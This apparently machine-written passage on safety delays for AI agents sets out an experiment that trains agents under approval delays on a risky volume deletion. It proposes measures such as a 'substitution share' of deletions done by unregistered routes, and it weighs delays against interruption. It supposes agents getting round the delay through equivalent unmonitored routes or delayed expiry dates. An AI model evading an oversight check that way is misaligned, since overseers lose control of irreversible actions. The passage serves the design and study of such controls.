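A developer can find out how a particular agent responds by training copies of it under different delays:

1. Build a task that sometimes calls for a risky effect, such as deleting a volume to free space, and make R, U and S all available. In half of the tasks, tell the agent several steps ahead that it will need the space.
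2. Train separate agents with delays of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10 steps on R, and repeat each one with several random seeds. An automatic reviewer should approve every request, so that cancellations don't affect the result.
3. Repeat everything without U, and then with a different learning algorithm or training log.

With five seeds, the runs with and without U total 70. For a large model, starting with delays of 0, 2 and 7 steps would take less compute. If training has a time limit, the experiment needs delays both shorter and longer than the one at which the agent runs out of spare time.

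The four measures are:

- **Registered requests:** how often the agent asks for R.
- **Total effects:** how many volumes disappear by any route. The developer should count the volumes themselves, not the commands, and keep counting after the episode ends in case the agent has set expiry dates.
- **Request timing:** how many steps before or after the need arises the agent makes its request.
- **Task success:** how often the agent frees the space without deleting anything still in use.

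Each of the five views would leave a different pattern as the delay on R grows:

| View | Registered requests | Total effects | Request timing | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information is lost, motive stays | Steady | Steady | Unchanged | Falls if volumes change during the wait |
| Delay is a cost | Fall | Fall equally | Unchanged | Holds if S does the job |
| Agent switches to an equivalent | Fall | Steady | Unchanged | Steady |
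| Agent plans around the wait | Steady, or rise if it asks speculatively | Steady | Earlier | Steady |
| Algorithm decides | Differ between algorithms | Differ | May differ | May differ |

Real results will probably be mixtures. To separate deterrence from substitution, the developer can calculate

substitution share = rise in unregistered effects / fall in registered effects

Suppose that without a delay, 1,000 tasks lead to 900 deletions, all through R. With a 5-step delay, there are 100 deletions through R and 780 by other routes. Deletions through R have fallen by 800, but deletions by other routes have replaced 780 of those, or 97.5%, so the delay has deterred almost nothing. If there were only 20 deletions by other routes, the share replaced would be 2.5%.

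### Harmless work

Most actions that a safety delay holds up would have been harmless. If an agent deletes 100 old volumes and one deletion is a mistake, the delay also holds up the other 99.

A common argument is that few actions need a delay, since only 0.8% of the tool calls Anthropic studied appeared irreversible. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends automatic rules for reversible, low-risk actions and human review for the rest. For example, there is little reason to delay an edit to a source file, because version control can undo a bad one.

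This reply is weaker for long tasks. If each call independently has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 calls has a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible call. A blocking 48-hour hold on those calls would stall more than half of such runs, although a non-blocking hold would delay only the work that depends on the result. The 0.8% is an average over many uses, and the share will be much higher for an agent that pays invoices.

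Another option is to let the agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Experienced Claude Code users do this in about 9% of the agent's turns, compared with 5% for new users. Interruption avoids delaying harmless work, but it comes too late for an irreversible action that takes only seconds. A delay is easiest to justify for those actions.
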